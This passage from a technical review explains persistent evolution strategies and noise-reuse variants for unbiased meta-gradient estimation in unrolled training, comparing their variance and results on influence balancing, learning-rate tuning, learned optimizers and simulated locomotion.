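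They also measured the variance on a tiny language model with five hidden units, splitting a sequence of 10,000 characters into between one and 10,000 unrolls. With more unrolls, the variance first fell and then grew linearly. PES can therefore be efficient when it divides a run into tens of unrolls, but it becomes very noisy with thousands.

If the loss is differentiable, ordinary backpropagation can replace some of the random estimate. Let $p_m$ be the derivative of $L_m$ with respect to the current copy of $\eta$, which requires backpropagating through only the latest $K$ updates. The combined estimator is

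$$p_m + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_{m-1})\big(L_m - \epsilon_m^{\top} p_m\big)\Big].$$

The first term gives the effect of $\eta$ within the current unroll. The second estimates its effect through earlier unrolls, after subtracting the part of the loss that the latest perturbation explains. With the same number of perturbed learners, this reduced the variance on the language model by a factor of ten to a hundred. It requires one additional, unperturbed learner and memory for $K$ updates.

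### Influence balancing

Vicol and colleagues first tested PES on influence balancing, a small system on which any short-horizon method gives misleading results. The state consists of 23 numbers. At each step, every number except the last becomes the average of itself and its right-hand neighbor, while the last is halved. The step then adds $\eta$ to the first ten numbers and subtracts it from the other 13. The loss is half the squared distance between the first number and 1.

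Raising $\eta$ immediately raises the first number. But the effect of the subtractions gradually moves left, and the first number eventually settles at $-6\eta$. The best value of $\eta$ is therefore $-1/6$. When $\eta$ started at 0.5, truncated backpropagation with windows of 1 or 10 steps moved it in the wrong direction.

Vicol and colleagues found in 2021 that a window of 100 steps moved $\eta$ in the right direction, but *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) shows the same window length moving $\eta$ in the wrong direction. Once the state has settled, the gradient changes sign at a window of about 110 steps, so 100 is close to the borderline.

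PES did nearly as well as an exact forward-mode derivative, but it used 1,000 perturbed copies to tune a single number. This system is hard for PES because it never resets, so the perturbations keep accumulating.

### Learning rates, optimizers and a swimmer

The MNIST experiment uses the same network and learning-rate schedule formula as Wu and colleagues' offline test. Each run had 5,000 updates, and the outer loop minimized the sum of the training losses. With unrolls of both 10 and 100 updates, truncated ES settled on poor schedules, while PES reached the region with the best ones. Both methods smooth the objective and used the same number of perturbed learners, so comparing them isolates truncation bias better than comparing ES with backpropagation. PES also succeeded when the score was validation accuracy, which has no useful derivative.

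This took a lot of computation, because one pass through a training run with 1,000 learners requires 5 million updates. PES with unrolls of 10 adjusts the schedule 500 times in that pass, whereas ordinary ES would adjust it only once.

PES was also better than truncated ES at training a learned optimizer. The optimizer trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier in runs of 1,000 updates, with unrolls of only four updates each. With PES, the optimizer reached lower losses, and its results varied less between random starting points.

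In another test, the outer loop tuned 29 settings of a Fashion-MNIST classifier: a learning rate and a momentum for each of 12 groups of weights, and the width of each of five layers. Each run lasted 1,000 updates, with unrolls of 10 updates and only ten perturbed learners. PES reached a lower validation loss than truncated ES or random search with the same computation. Random search was at a disadvantage because it drew its settings from wider ranges. But PES also started with poor settings, so most of its lead probably came from improving them.

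In the last test, Swimmer, a simulated body learns to swim. ES adjusts the policy's weights directly, and each unroll covers 100 actions of a 1,000-action episode. Truncated ES failed to learn the task. PES did as well as ES run on complete episodes and needed slightly fewer total steps. The bias is similar to that in the other tests, but it concerns the delayed effects of actions rather than of weight updates.

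### Keeping the same perturbation

In 2023, two groups independently proposed nearly the same improvement. Both methods draw one perturbation for each learner at the start of its run and keep it until the end. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky call theirs ES-Single, and Li and colleagues call theirs noise-reuse evolution strategies. The program no longer needs a running total, because it multiplies every loss by the same $\epsilon$. If $\eta$ stays fixed, the estimates from a run add up to exactly the whole-run ES estimate.

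With one pair of learners and $P$ meta-parameters, the variance for quadratic losses is

$$(P+1)\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2,$$

however many unrolls the run contains. In the two-step example this gives $2 \times 4 = 8$, compared with 17 for PES. The PES variance is higher because the second perturbation has no effect on the second loss, but the program still multiplies that loss by it.

PES can also be less noisy than a fixed perturbation. If each of the two losses instead equals the value of $\eta$ in its own unroll, the variance with a fixed perturbation is again 8, but with PES it is 5, because the two independent perturbations partly average out. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky found that, on their tiny language model, PES had slightly lower variance than a fixed perturbation with 10 to 100 unrolls per run, but much higher variance with many more.

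This seems to contradict a theorem by Li and colleagues. They consider a family of estimators that draw a new perturbation every so often, and prove that drawing only one per run gives the lowest variance. For a loss at a given step, new perturbations add the term

$$\frac{P}{2}\sum_{j,\,j'} \lVert g_j - g_{j'}\rVert^2,$$

where $g_j$ is the part of the gradient that comes from the stretch with perturbation $j$. The term disappears when there is only one stretch.

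The theorem concerns a learner that contributes an estimate from one randomly chosen unroll, so perturbations from different unrolls cannot average out. The language-model measurements sum the estimates over an entire run. The theorem is therefore the better guide when many learners are at different points in training, and the measurements are better when learners move through a run together.

### Results with a fixed perturbation

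The improvement was largest when there were many unrolls. On influence balancing, ES-Single worked with only four perturbed copies. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky also tuned the MNIST schedule with unrolls of a single update, so each run had 5,000 unrolls. With an outer learning rate of 0.01, PES diverged while ES-Single settled on a good schedule. Reducing the rate to 0.001 made PES stable but much slower. With unrolls of 10 updates, the two methods found similar schedules, though PES sometimes drifted away from the optimum.

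They also trained a learned optimizer on runs of 5,000 updates with unrolls of 10. Truncated ES failed because of its bias and PES did poorly because of its noise, while ES-Single reached much lower losses. ES-Single also beat PES at tuning the same 29 settings as before.

Li and colleagues used their noise-reuse method to train an optimizer with 1,762 weights on runs of 1,000 updates. PES took five times as long to reach a loss that noise reuse reached early on, and ES on complete runs took nine times as long. Truncated ES never reached that loss. Complete-episode ES needed about 10 times as many consecutive environment steps as noise reuse on Swimmer and about 60 times as many on HalfCheetah, another simulated body. These figures assume perfect parallel computing, which favors short unrolls, but noise reuse also needed the fewest steps in total. PES was slower on Swimmer and failed to solve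 HalfCheetah.

With a fixed perturbation, each pair of learners tests only one direction in the space of meta-parameters until its run ends. Ten learners can test only five directions during a run, even if the outer loop is adjusting thousands of numbers. This matters little when runs are short, because new perturbations are drawn often, but it could be a serious limitation when tuning one very long run. Drawing a new perturbation every few hundred unrolls would be a compromise, and both papers describe estimators that allow this.

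### Noise when short-term and long-term effects conflict

Li and colleagues also compare noise reuse with ES on complete runs at equal computation. One pair of learners that completes a run of $M$ unrolls uses as much computation as $M$ pairs that each train for one unroll, but the $M$ pairs can work in parallel and test $M$ directions instead of one. Li and colleagues prove that the average of the $M$ pairs' gradient estimates has lower variance than the single pair's estimate if the gradients of different unrolls mostly agree, which they expect in practice.

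Short-horizon bias is most harmful when those gradients disagree. In the two-step example, the gradients of the first and second losses are $+1$ and $-3$. Complete-run ES has a variance of 8, while the average of two noise-reuse pairs at random points in the run has a variance of 28, partly because both pairs may land in the same unroll. If both gradients were $+1$, complete-run ES would still have a variance of 8, but the noise-reuse average would have a variance of 4. Noise reuse is unbiased in both cases, but it needs more learners when immediate and delayed effects conflict.

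Truncated ES also had a higher variance than whole-lifetime ES in Vuorio and colleagues' bandit experiment, because it averaged over windows from random points in the lifetime.

### Scoring only the end of training

Most of these experiments minimize the sum or average of the losses over a run. Even with unbiased gradients, this objective favors fast early progress over a slightly better final loss. To target the final loss, the outer loop can score each unroll by its change in loss, $L_m - L_{m-1}$, where $L_m$ is now the loss at the end of unroll $m$. These changes add up to $L_M - L_0$, and $L_0$ does not depend on $\eta$.

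This works better with a fixed perturbation than with PES. If the program multiplies every change by the same $\epsilon$, the intermediate losses cancel and leave $\epsilon(L_M - L_0)$. With PES, the sum becomes

$$\xi_M L_M - \xi_1 L_0 - \sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \epsilon_{m+1} L_m.$$

The terms in the last sum average to zero because the loss at the end of an unroll can't depend on the next perturbation, but they add noise. In a test of tuning a learning-rate schedule for Fashion-MNIST to minimize the final training loss, ES-Single followed a much smoother path than PES and reached the best loss sooner.

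### Learned rewards and losses

None of the three papers applies its method to a learned reward or a neural-network loss. The closest case is a linear regression whose training loss has only one adjustable number, the strength of a penalty on large weights. Tuning this strength changes what the learner optimizes. Vicol and colleagues used unrolls of one update and four perturbed learners, and PES found the right strength from every starting value they tried. Truncated ES was biased here too, so the problem isn't limited to step sizes.

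ELO used PES in 2026, but for learned optimizers. Its long chains of resumed practice runs are difficult for PES because perturbations accumulate from one run to the next. Keeping one perturbation for a whole chain would avoid this, but the chain would then test only one direction for tens of thousands of updates.

An unbiased method with short unrolls could adjust a learned update rule much more often than the whole-lifetime ES used by Lu and colleagues and by Jackson and colleagues. In Learned Policy Gradient, a lifetime contains 160 to 4,600 unrolls of five updates. PES had its lowest variance at 10 to 100 unrolls, well below most of that range, so a fixed perturbation looks more suitable.

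Exploration would still be difficult, because it reduces returns early and increases them later, and this kind of conflict makes noise reuse noisier than complete-run ES. Chance variation in agents' returns adds further noise.

Noise reuse would still make it easier to test whether truncation kept TA-LPG from adapting to the length of training. A researcher could compare noise reuse with truncated ES, using the same five-update unrolls for both, and the two versions would differ mainly in their horizon.
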